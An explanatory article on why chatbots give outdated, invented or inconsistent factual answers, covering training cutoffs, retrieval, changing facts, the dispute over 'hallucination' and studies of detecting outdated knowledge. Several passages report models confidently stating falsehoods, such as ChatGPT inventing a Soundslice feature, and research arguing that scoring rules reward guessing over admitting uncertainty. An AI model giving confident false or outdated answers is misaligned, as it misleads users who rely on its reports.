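# Why chatbots give wrong or different factual answers when information changes

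## How a chatbot answers a factual question, and how facts change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them who wrote a song, who runs a company or how many albums a band has made, and the answer may differ from one month to the next. The fact may have changed in between, in which case both answers can be right. The chatbot may also have given outdated information, used a different web page, or worded its answer differently by chance. A user who sees only the two answers cannot tell which of these happened. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a chatbot produces an answer and how facts change over time.

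### Answering from model memory

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program trained to write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The model takes in the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every word and fragment in its vocabulary. The software then picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. After the words "The chemical symbol for gold is", a good model assigns nearly all of the probability to "Au".

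Those probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the model over a very large amount of text, compares each prediction with the piece that came next, and adjusts the weights to make the right piece a little more probable. Through this process, the weights come to encode facts that recur in the text, along with grammar, spelling and style. The factual knowledge in the weights is usually called model memory. It isn't stored as separate entries, so an engineer can't look up the number of albums a band has released and overwrite it.

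A model's memory depends on its training data. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as text produced by other models. Further training then turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. To test the model's memory alone, Anthropic asked it factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also gave slightly more wrong answers, so a newer model does not necessarily make fewer errors.

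Once training ends, the weights stay the same, no matter what questions the chatbot answers or what happens in the world.

### The training cutoff

The makers of a model have to stop collecting text before they release it. The training cutoff is the date after which the model's training data contains little or nothing. An event after that date can't have affected the weights, however large the model is. *FreshLLMs*, an early study of the problem, found in 2023 that making models bigger did not reliably improve their answers to questions about fast-changing facts.

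A model's knowledge can become less complete before its training data ends. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives two dates for that model: the end of the training data, and a "reliable" cutoff, up to which the company considers the model's knowledge most complete and dependable. Both are in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data, five months after the reliable cutoff of February 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training text contains less about the last months before the data ends.

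Three recent models were released two to six months after their cutoffs. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, two to three months after its cutoff. OpenAI's own page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, and *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the rollout began on 3 September, four months later. Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four models in its current line, including Fable 5.2. For OpenAI's newest model, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, gives a release date of 17 November 2026 and a cutoff of 18 May, about six months earlier.

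Google's gaps have been wider. Google's *Gemini models* lists a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google last updated in November 2025. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026, thirteen months after the same cutoff, according to *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), which compiles such dates for 20 models. Google states no cutoff for Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*. Jozefiak found that the makers had published a cutoff for only 10 of the 20 models.

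These figures are all for the day of release, when the gap is smallest. The gap then grows by a day every day until the user moves to a newer model. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, so a business that builds a product on it could still be serving answers from a memory more than fourteen months old.

### Looking things up

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which gives the model passages from a database or the web as a second source. The surrounding software runs a search, which has several stages, and places the text it finds alongside the user's question. The model then predicts its answer from both. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, but it means that a newspaper report published in the morning can shape an answer given later the same day.

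A chatbot that can search does not search every time, though. OpenAI lists web search and file search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, but users cannot tell from that list whether the model searched for a particular answer. Two people may ask the same model the same question on the same day, and one may get an answer from the model's memory while the other gets one from a web page.

Makers also add some news by hand to a chatbot's standing instructions, a block of text that typically precedes every conversation. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced part of the instructions for Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026. They included a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The notice includes the statement that "Claude knows about them only from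 this notice". This method works for a few events that the maker expects people to ask about, but nobody could write a notice for every fact that changes, such as each band's latest album.

### Questions with a hidden date

Whether an answer is correct depends on both the question and the date. Someone who asks "What is the interest rate set by the European Central Bank?" means the rate today, though the question doesn't mention a date. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, use this example to show what is wrong with treating answers as permanently true or false, as most tests of question answering have done.

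A changing fact is one for which the correct answer depends on the date being asked about. That date is usually the day someone asks, but a question can specify another. The answer to "How many albums had the band made by the end of 2025?" doesn't change once 2025 is over. Writing the date into a question therefore turns a changing fact into a fixed one.

Words like "current" and "latest" show that a question's answer depends on the date. Often the only sign is a present-tense verb, as in "How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?", one of the questions in *FreshLLMs*. Chatbot makers commonly include today's date in the model's standing instructions, which helps it work out how old its information is but gives it no newer information.

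### How fast facts change

Facts go out of date at very different speeds. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 test questions that includes three groups based on how quickly the answers change: never-changing, slow-changing (the answer typically changes over several years) and fast-changing (within a year or less). A fourth group contains questions with a false premise. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) uses the same three speeds but extends "slow" to as much as ten years.

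Facts that never change, such as who wrote a song or which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for, are the easy case. But a fact in this category may still have changed once. One of the never-changing questions in FreshQA asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family, *To the Lighthouse*, has entered the public domain in the United States. The answer changed permanently from no to yes on 1 January 2023, but a model whose training data ended in 2022 could only have learned the old answer.

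The number of albums a band has made is a slow fact. This week's number one and the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, an annual German board game prize, are fast facts. How much the speed matters depends on the gap between the model's cutoff and the question. If a band releases an album exactly every three years, the chance that a new one falls within a four-month gap is 4 in 36, or one in nine. With a thirteen-month gap, it is 13 in 36, or more than one in three. A weekly chart is replaced about seventeen times in four months, so the model's memory of it is practically useless.

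Piryani and colleagues use a finer scale for how quickly an answer changes, with twelve steps from "within an hour" to "never". The speed itself can also vary. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and then not at all for years. They count 1,121 of their 4,031 questions as varying in this way, but that share, more than a quarter, may be too high. A language model assigned the speeds in thirteen separate runs per question, and any question with differing results counted as varying, so some of the variation may only reflect inconsistent labelling by the model. *HalluLens* (2025), a later collection of tests that includes FreshQA, also notes that FreshQA's questions can move from one class to another over time and that the answers need regular updating.

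This sorting is useful because a chatbot that can search has to decide whether a question needs a search. But judging how quickly a fact changes is difficult. Piryani and colleagues had six open models place questions on the twelve-step scale without worked examples. The models chose the expected step for 29 to 40 percent of the questions and came within one step for 60 to 76 percent. These models were fairly small and much less capable than current ones. In a check of 240 questions, graduate students chose the expected step 76 percent of the time, so the scale was not obvious to people either.

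Neither scale has a place for facts that stay the same while the record of them is corrected. For a long time publishers and performers credited the *Trumpet Voluntary* to Henry Purcell, but scholars later established that Jeremiah Clarke had written it. Someone who said "Purcell" in 1900 was wrong, though not to blame, whereas someone who says a band has four albums is right until the fifth comes out. On a scale that measures the expected time until an answer changes, the composer of a piece belongs under "never", so a chatbot that skips the search for facts of that kind would miss the correction.

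### An example: the fifth album

The examples from here on use an invented band. It released four studio albums (new recordings, not live albums or compilations) well before the end of 2025, and releases a fifth on 10 May 2026. A chatbot's language model has a training cutoff of December 2025, so its model memory can contain only the first four. A music database adds the new album on 12 May. An old magazine page about the band, which nobody has updated in years, still gives the total as four.

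A user asks "How many studio albums have they made?" on three days in May. The hidden date is the day of asking.

| Day of the question | Correct answer | Model memory | Music database | Magazine page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | Four | Four | Four | Four |
| 11 May 2026 | Five | Four | Four | Four |
| 20 May 2026 | Five | Four | Five | Four |

On 1 May the chatbot answers correctly whichever source it uses. On 11 May all three sources are wrong, and a user who checked the chatbot's "four" against the database would find the same number. By 20 May the database has the right number, but a chatbot that answers from memory or finds the magazine page in a search will still answer "four". The magazine page, which has not changed, was correct until 9 May and has been wrong since.

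## Outdated, invented and correctly updated answers

Whether an answer is correct depends on the facts on the date it is given. In the example, the chatbot answers on 1 May that the band has made four studio albums, and on 20 May that it has made five. Both answers are right. If it answered "five" on 20 May and "four" the next day, the second answer would be wrong.

### Writing a fact with its date

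Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, treat a fact as a pair: an entity, such as the United States, and a relation, such as "head of government". They write the correct answer at time t as a*(fact, t). Behind the notation is a dated history, in which each answer has a start and an end. If "albums" stands for the pair (the band, number of studio albums), then:

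- a*(albums, 1 May 2026) = four
- a*(albums, 20 May 2026) = five

If a chatbot gives different answers to the same question on two days, both can be right only if the correct answer changed in between. In that case, the second answer is a correct update. A late correction can look the same, though. A chatbot that says "four" on 11 May and "five" on 20 May has gone from wrong to right, because the album was already out on 11 May.

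Two answers count as different only if they differ in meaning, so "Five" and "They have released five studio albums" are the same answer. Differences in precision are harder to classify. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Their software treated these as different meanings, although both are true, and they present the case as a failure of their method.

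### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry and colleagues sort answers by whether the fact has changed since the model's training cutoff, and by whether the answer matches the correct one, an earlier one, or no recorded answer. In their example, the question is who coaches a team in 2026. A coached the team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since.

The first case is a model with a 2024 cutoff. The coach hasn't changed since then, so the model could have learned the right answer. If it names C, the answer is *stable-correct*. If it names A or B, the answer is an *anachronism*, an answer that was once right but comes from a model that could have learned the current one.

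A model with a 2022 cutoff can't have learned about C's appointment. If it names B, who was the coach at the cutoff, the answer is *obsolete-current*. If it names A, who had left by then, the answer is *stale-recall*. If it names D, who appears nowhere in the team's history, the answer is *confabulation*.

Examples of the first four categories are easy to find. Llama 2, a small older model with a September 2022 cutoff, named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Shapiro held the office (obsolete-current). It named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left before the cutoff (stale-recall). It named Toshiba instead of Sharp as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020 (anachronism). However, it correctly named Carney as the head of the Bank of England in 2014.

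None of the five categories covers a right answer about a fact that has changed, such as "C" from the model with the 2022 cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues label that outcome separately in their appendix. A model working from memory could produce it by luck, or because the club announced the appointment early. A chatbot that searches should normally produce it.

The table applies the scheme to the band. The model's cutoff is December 2025, and the date for comparison is the day of the question.

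| Day of the question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer | Category | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | Four | Four | Stable-correct | Correct |
| 1 May 2026 | Three | Four | Anachronism | Outdated |
| 20 May 2026 | Five | Five | None of the five | Correctly updated |
| 20 May 2026 | Four | Five | Obsolete-current | Outdated |
| 20 May 2026 | Three | Five | Stale-recall | Outdated |
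| 20 May 2026 | Seven | Five | Confabulation | Probably invented |

The last row includes the word "probably" because a missing match doesn't prove that the chatbot invented the answer. Elbadry and colleagues, who checked answers against Wikidata, a public database of facts, give this warning themselves. The database may have a gap, or the software may fail to recognise a variant of a name. In the band's case, "seven" could come from a web page that also counts two live albums.

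### When the categories are hard to apply

A chatbot that answers "five" on 1 May is wrong, but the same answer is right nine days later. A false answer about Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit, also became true. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025), one of the site's developers, describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among its failed uploads. The screenshots showed text tablature, a simple way to write guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. ChatGPT was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it, but the site had never supported this. The company considered adding disclaimers but decided to build the importer instead. Holovaty published this account on 7 July 2025, and Soundslice included the importer in a list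 of new features dated 1 August.

The sentence "You can import text tablature into Soundslice" was therefore an invention in the spring of 2025 and true by August. It was still a wrong answer in the spring, when people who followed it got a failed upload. A Soundslice help page now confirms the claim, with limits: the importer turns every note into a quarter note and always assumes 4/4 time. A model trained before the change is now right by accident if it still repeats its old invention, and outdated if it correctly learned from older pages that the site couldn't read tablature.

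Questions with no stated date pose a different problem, because the chatbot has to work out which time the user means, and it isn't always the day of asking. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, gives the example "What caused the economic crisis during Trump's presidency?", which could refer to either term. According to the survey, systems often assume the most recent crisis or miss the ambiguity altogether. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) reports that performance fell by 40 to 48 percent when researchers deleted the dates from test questions. Not all of that drop represents false answers, because a question without a date may have several correct answers, while the test still accepts only the original one. A chatbot can avoid part of the problem by dating its answer. For example, "Four, as of December 2025" is still true on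 20 May, though it isn't what the user wanted to know.

A chatbot can also copy a falsehood accurately. In December 2024 Willison searched Google for "encanto 2" and got an AI-written summary of a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot, directors and a release date four months in the past. The details came from a wiki where fans post ideas for imaginary sequels. This answer is best called a copied error, rather than an outdated or invented one, because it was never correct and the model took it from a page it was given. The wiki was hardly at fault, since it describes its contents as fan-made, but the opening of Google's summary left that out.

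Finally, good sources may disagree. Suppose the band also released a six-track record, which one respected discography counts as a studio album and another lists separately. On 20 May the first gives six albums and the second gives five, so a*(albums, 20 May 2026) has no single value until someone decides what counts as an album. Elbadry and colleagues avoided most such conflicts by using one database and keeping only years in which the post had one holder throughout. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that any test of false answers needs an explicit rule for conflicts between sources, and they concede that the rule may be subjective. A chatbot that says "five" one day and "six" the next is inconsistent, but neither number is simply false. The better answer gives both and mentions the six-track record.

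### The dispute over "hallucination"

Reporters and programmers called the Soundslice episode a hallucination, as in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*. The label was more contentious in the *Encanto* case. Willison had used it there too, but some readers replied that the model had only summarised the text it was given. He accepted that it was not a classic hallucination, but maintained that Google's system as a whole had made false statements about the world.

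Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. Liu and colleagues trace the word to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for anything the original document didn't support, even if it was true. Later it came to include fluent statements that are false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "hallucination" in this last, broad sense, for plausible falsehoods stated with too much confidence. In one example, which anyone would call an invention, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. An outdated album count is also a plausible falsehood. Some classifications go further, such as the one in *HAD* (2025), which explicitly lists confusion between time periods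 as a type of hallucination.

There is a good case for the broad usage. Someone who books a venue using a wrong date is no better off if that date was once correct. The broad usage is also easier to apply, since an answer key is enough to identify a falsehood, whereas tracing its source requires a dated history or access to the training data.

The argument for using "hallucination" more narrowly is that different errors need different remedies. *HalluLens* reserves the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text supplied to it. Its example is a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This is false after the 2024 Games in Paris, but it agrees with what the model learned, so the paper doesn't count it as a hallucination. It does count a confident description of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop. Training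 a model to decline when it is unsure would help with the bookshop error, but correcting the Olympics answer takes newer information.

Under this usage, a true statement can be a hallucination. If a document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in one of its tests, where an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains a single claim that the supplied text doesn't support, even if the claim is true. Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so the *HalluLens* tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in.

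Others would narrow the word "hallucination" further or replace it. In September 2025 Willison quoted Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, complaining that the word had become "nearly worthless" because people now apply it to any error. Willison agreed that it is often misapplied. Farquhar and colleagues prefer "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they vary with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in generating the text. They separate these from errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data, and call the single broad category unhelpful. If a model gave the answer "seven albums" on every attempt, the error would fit Elbadry and colleagues' category but would not be a confabulation.

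Kalai and colleagues suggest that the choice of definition matters less than it seems. They prove that a model can make errors even if its training data contains none. They point out that this result also covers hallucination defined as text with no basis in the training data, because a false statement can't have a basis in data that is entirely true. That reasoning fails when facts change. In December 2025 every accurate page about the band listed four albums, so a model that learned from those pages gives a false answer in late May, even though the answer has a basis in its training data.

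Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who calls an answer a hallucination should first specify what counts as the truth. The answer "four" is false when compared with the world on 20 May but true when compared with the training data. The right comparison depends on the purpose. Calling every false answer a hallucination is adequate for counting how often people receive false information. It works poorly for explaining why an answer changed, because the word then covers both answers that used to be right and answers that never were. The terms "outdated answer" and "invented answer" distinguish the two.

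### Consistency and correctness

Many people would find the following argument natural:

1. A reliable chatbot gives the same answer every time.
2. This chatbot changed its answer.
3. So this chatbot is unreliable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false for facts that change. If the album count changes between 1 May and 20 May, a chatbot that gives the same count on both dates must be wrong at least once, so a reliable chatbot has to change its answer.

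The premise can be corrected to say that a reliable chatbot gives the same answer to the same question about the same date. The second premise must then change too, because a change in the answer between two days in May is no longer enough to show that the chatbot is unreliable. A fair test would be to ask on both days how many studio albums the band had made by the end of 2025. The answer should be "four" each time. If the chatbot answers "four" and then "five", at least one answer is wrong, and the complaint is justified.

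Even when two answers about the same date conflict, the later one may be the better one. Suppose a user asks on 11 May how many albums a band has made, and the chatbot says "four" because the music database is out of date. On 20 May, the user asks how many albums the band had made as of 11 May, and the chatbot says "five". The first answer was wrong, and the chatbot has since corrected it. Similarly, a chatbot that once credited the *Trumpet Voluntary* to Purcell and now credits it to Clarke has corrected an error.

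Consistency isn't enough to make an answer correct either. On 20 May a chatbot that relies on its memory may say "four" twenty times in a row, which passes the repaired test but is wrong every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are in open models on science and trivia questions. For each question they took the model's preferred answer and generated fifteen more with some randomness. If all sixteen meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a self-consistent error. As models got larger, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Checking for disagreement among repeated answers detected self-consistent errors about as well as a coin toss, or worse. Elbadry and colleagues got a similar result for changed facts, although they found a separate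 signal inside the models that did much better. Both groups used models that are small or old by current standards, but this check can't detect errors in a model of any size if its answers never disagree.

Asking a different model can be more informative. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Outdated answers may well be an exception. Two models with cutoffs before 10 May would both have learned that the band has four albums, so on 20 May they would both give that outdated answer.

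## What a model remembers about facts that have changed

A model trained after a fact has changed can learn the new answer, but its training data still contains the old one. Suppose a band released its fifth album in May 2026 and a model's training cutoff is August 2026. The training data includes years of reviews and biographies that list four albums, and about three months of pages that list five. Training makes the model better at predicting all of these pages, and no step removes the outdated number, so both numbers end up with some probability.

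### Old text in new training data

The imbalance can be larger than the dates suggest, because recently collected data contains many old pages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in early open models. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and tested how well each model predicted each version. A model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data, so the month whose versions it predicts best shows which version of Wikipedia its memory is closest to. The researchers call this month the effective cutoff.

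For three models trained on the Pile dataset, the effective cutoff was March 2020, which is also the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in 2019. The training data for another model, FalconRW, left out Wikipedia's own site, but other websites had copied its articles, so the model best predicted them as they stood around January 2020.

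Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New web crawls (automated collections of pages) still pick up a lot of old material, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. So the old magazine page about the band could enter the training data again with each crawl. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about current models.

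Models show a similar lag in medical knowledge. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of guidelines from the same medical organisations and turned 721 differences into multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, a model from 2025, chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the outdated one 15 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose the outdated one 25 percent of the time.

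Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent. It would have dropped sharply at the model's cutoff if the model knew everything before that date and nothing after it. Guan and colleagues suggest that accuracy declined because newer guidelines appear less often in training data, which is plausible, but they did not count how often each guideline appeared.

### Two answers in the same memory

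An outdated answer doesn't prove that the new answer is missing from the model's memory. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied cases where both are present, which they call parametric temporal conflict ("parameters" is another word for weights). They define it by two conditions:

- When the question has no date, the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one.
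- When the question includes a date after the change, the model gives the new answer a much higher probability than the old one.

To look for such conflicts, they took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, head coaches and chairpersons. For each change, they compared a question such as "Who is the head coach of this team?" with one that began "As of" and a date. They discarded a change if the model gave the new name a very low probability even with the date, because the model might never have learned it. This left 28 to 66 percent of the changes, depending on the model.

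Among the changes the researchers kept, the conflict appeared in 4.1 percent for the smallest of the four models and 10.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Putting a short date in front of the question, as in "In 2023: ...", restored the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. This is partly because a case only counted as a conflict if another dated wording had already brought out the newer name. A more informative comparison is with a general instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, which restored the newer name in only 15 to 42 percent of the same cases.

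Hossain and colleagues also intervened inside the models, which process text in a series of layers that each pass on a large set of numbers. They copied these numbers at one layer from a run with the dated question into a run with the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer to the new name in 72 to 85 percent of cases, which is good evidence that the weights already contained the information needed.

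The 4.1 and 10.3 percent figures are not error rates for chatbots, because the models had not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the researchers compared the probabilities of two given names instead of letting the models write freely. They suspect that the older name gets the higher probability because it appeared more often in training, but they tested this only indirectly.

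### Vietnam's new map

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested the answers that 67 current models wrote about addresses changed by a reform in Vietnam. On 1 July 2025, the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 districts. The reform changed thousands of addresses at once, and official tables list the correct new ones. For example, Hòa Hiệp commune used to be in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. The main test gave a model an old address like Hòa Hiệp's and asked which province it was in.

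Phan and Nguyen first checked which models had learned about the reform. A model passed if it gave only the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models passed. When the question didn't mention the reform, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11 percent of the addresses. Adding "as of" with a recent month and year raised that share to 100 percent for six of the 20 models, although a few weaker ones improved much less.

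Some recent models did better without any hint. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone for 52 percent of the addresses and Grok 4.7 for 41 percent. The strict count also slightly understates how well Claude Fable 5.1 did. It gave the new province alone only 2 percent of the time, but 86 percent of its answers mentioned it, usually after the old one.

A question that names an abolished district could be read as asking about the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards (the smallest units) by their new official names, with no district. For names that had also existed before the reform, a DeepSeek model still gave the old province 82 percent of the time. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of their answers. Naming the old district may therefore partly explain the results for these two Claude models, but it doesn't explain the DeepSeek results.

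Where the date appears also matters. Putting today's date in the standing instructions, as chatbot makers commonly do, often had little effect. With reasoning switched off, so that models answered without first writing out intermediate steps, 10 of 12 still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. Putting an "as of" date in the question itself usually worked better. With that date in the question and reasoning switched on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

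In *Engram Injection* (2026), researchers trained an add-on to a language model on 25 pairs of old and new facts. When given only the date, the model preferred the new fact after the change just 38 percent of the time. Extra training to rank the new fact above the old one raised this to about 80 percent.

It helps to include the date in the question, but doing so can also introduce errors. With a date in the question, two of the models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, were about 20 percentage points less accurate on wards that had not changed province, wrongly placing some of them in a neighbouring one.

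A model's memory of a change can also be incomplete. GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 correctly named the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. But they named only 40 to 65 percent of the new wards correctly, even when the question mentioned the reform. A model may therefore give the correct new province together with a ward that no longer exists.

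Phan and Nguyen studied one reform in one language, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Models also don't always recall the older answer better. When Guan and colleagues asked for the recommendation in an older medical guideline, models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as when asked for the current one. This may be because some of the "current" guidelines were more than ten years old, so other texts had had plenty of time to repeat them.

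Guan and colleagues also tested whether models knew when a guideline had changed. Using guidelines that had changed once, they asked whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. The answers should have switched once, in the year of the change. GPT-5's answers did so in under 4 percent of cases and followed no coherent pattern in 78 percent. The reported percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 55 cases, so they are rough, but adding a year to the question did not reliably produce the answer for that year.

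### Why models guess

When a model's memory contains no answer at all, it may invent one, and Kalai and colleagues offer two reasons for this.

The first reason is that some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by treating the model as a sorter of true and false statements. They take a mixture that is half true and half false, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a model that has only learned to predict text, they prove that:

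rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − two corrections

If the model sorts true statements from false ones no better than a coin toss, it sorts half of them wrongly, and nearly everything it generates on the subject is false. This estimate is subject to two corrections. The first is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second is small when the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, which is the goal of training on text prediction.

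The same approach gives the rule of thumb that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much had not been seen. Capital cities appear often in the training text, so models rarely get them wrong.

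Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests discourage that answer, which is the second reason models guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit. On the nine, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Companies choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they may end up favouring versions that guess.

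Their proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the rule in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering should pay. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) The average score is then 4p − 3. A model that is 80 percent likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent likely to be right loses 0.2.

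Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, under scoring rules that deduct points for wrong answers. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty was larger, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

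The scoring rule can change which model looks best. In the medical test, GPT-4.1 answered 71 percent of the questions correctly and 20 percent wrongly, and it never chose "I don't know". The older GPT-4o answered 45 percent correctly and 9 percent wrongly, and chose "I don't know" for 37 percent. The remaining responses were invalid and are counted as zero here. GPT-4.1 is well ahead on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses 3 points, GPT-4o leads by about 17 points to 11 per hundred questions. GPT-4o also chose outdated recommendations less often, 8 percent of the time against 17, though it gave far fewer correct answers too.

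### Confident and out of date

Penalties for wrong answers discourage a model from guessing when it is unsure. They do much less to prevent outdated answers, because a model can be confident about something that used to be true. The argument about facts seen only once doesn't apply to the band's album count, which appears on many pages in the training data.

Suppose the chatbot's model, with its December 2025 cutoff, is 95 percent confident on 20 May that the band has made four albums. Under the rule with a 3-point penalty, answering has an expected score of 0.8 points. The model answers "four" and loses 3 points because its confidence, though reasonable for December, didn't account for what had changed by May.

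A better model would allow for the chance of a new album. If the band releases one exactly every three years, and the model has learned this but not the date of the last one, the chance of a release within five months is 5 in 36. The probability that "four" is still right then falls from 95 percent to about 82 percent. That is still above the threshold, so the model should answer, and its answer would still be wrong. After thirteen months the probability is about 61 percent, and the model should decline or search. The penalty therefore helps with outdated answers only if the model's confidence reflects how likely the fact is to have changed.

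### Looking for signs of change inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether confidence does this. They put together 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. For each of six open models, they marked which facts had changed between the model's training cutoff and April 2026.

They then trained a "drift probe" for each model, a simple formula that multiplies the numbers the model computes internally while answering by weights and adds up the results. A high score means the fact has probably changed. The researchers trained each probe on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the model's cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have done well just by detecting the year in the question.

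The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The drift probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models. Existing methods, which look for signs of uncertainty, inconsistency or error, averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

Text from before a model's cutoff can suggest that a later change is likely, for instance because a post changes hands often. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether this explains the probe's results, using a formula based only on the number of changes per year before the cutoff. If a post changes hands once every four years on average, the formula puts the chance of a change within two years at 39 percent. On facts with at least one earlier change, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than any of the confidence-based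 methods, while the probe reached 0.91. The probe must therefore detect something more than the rate of change, but the researchers did not establish what in the training data produces the additional signal.

Such a score could help a chatbot decide when to search. In a simulation, Elbadry and colleagues checked the highest-scoring 20 percent of questions against Wikidata. Checking the same number of questions at random would find about 20 percent of the outdated answers. The drift probe found 63 percent, the formula based on past changes 49 percent, and a measure of the model's uncertainty about the first word 45 percent. A probe trained to detect wrong answers in general found 29 percent.

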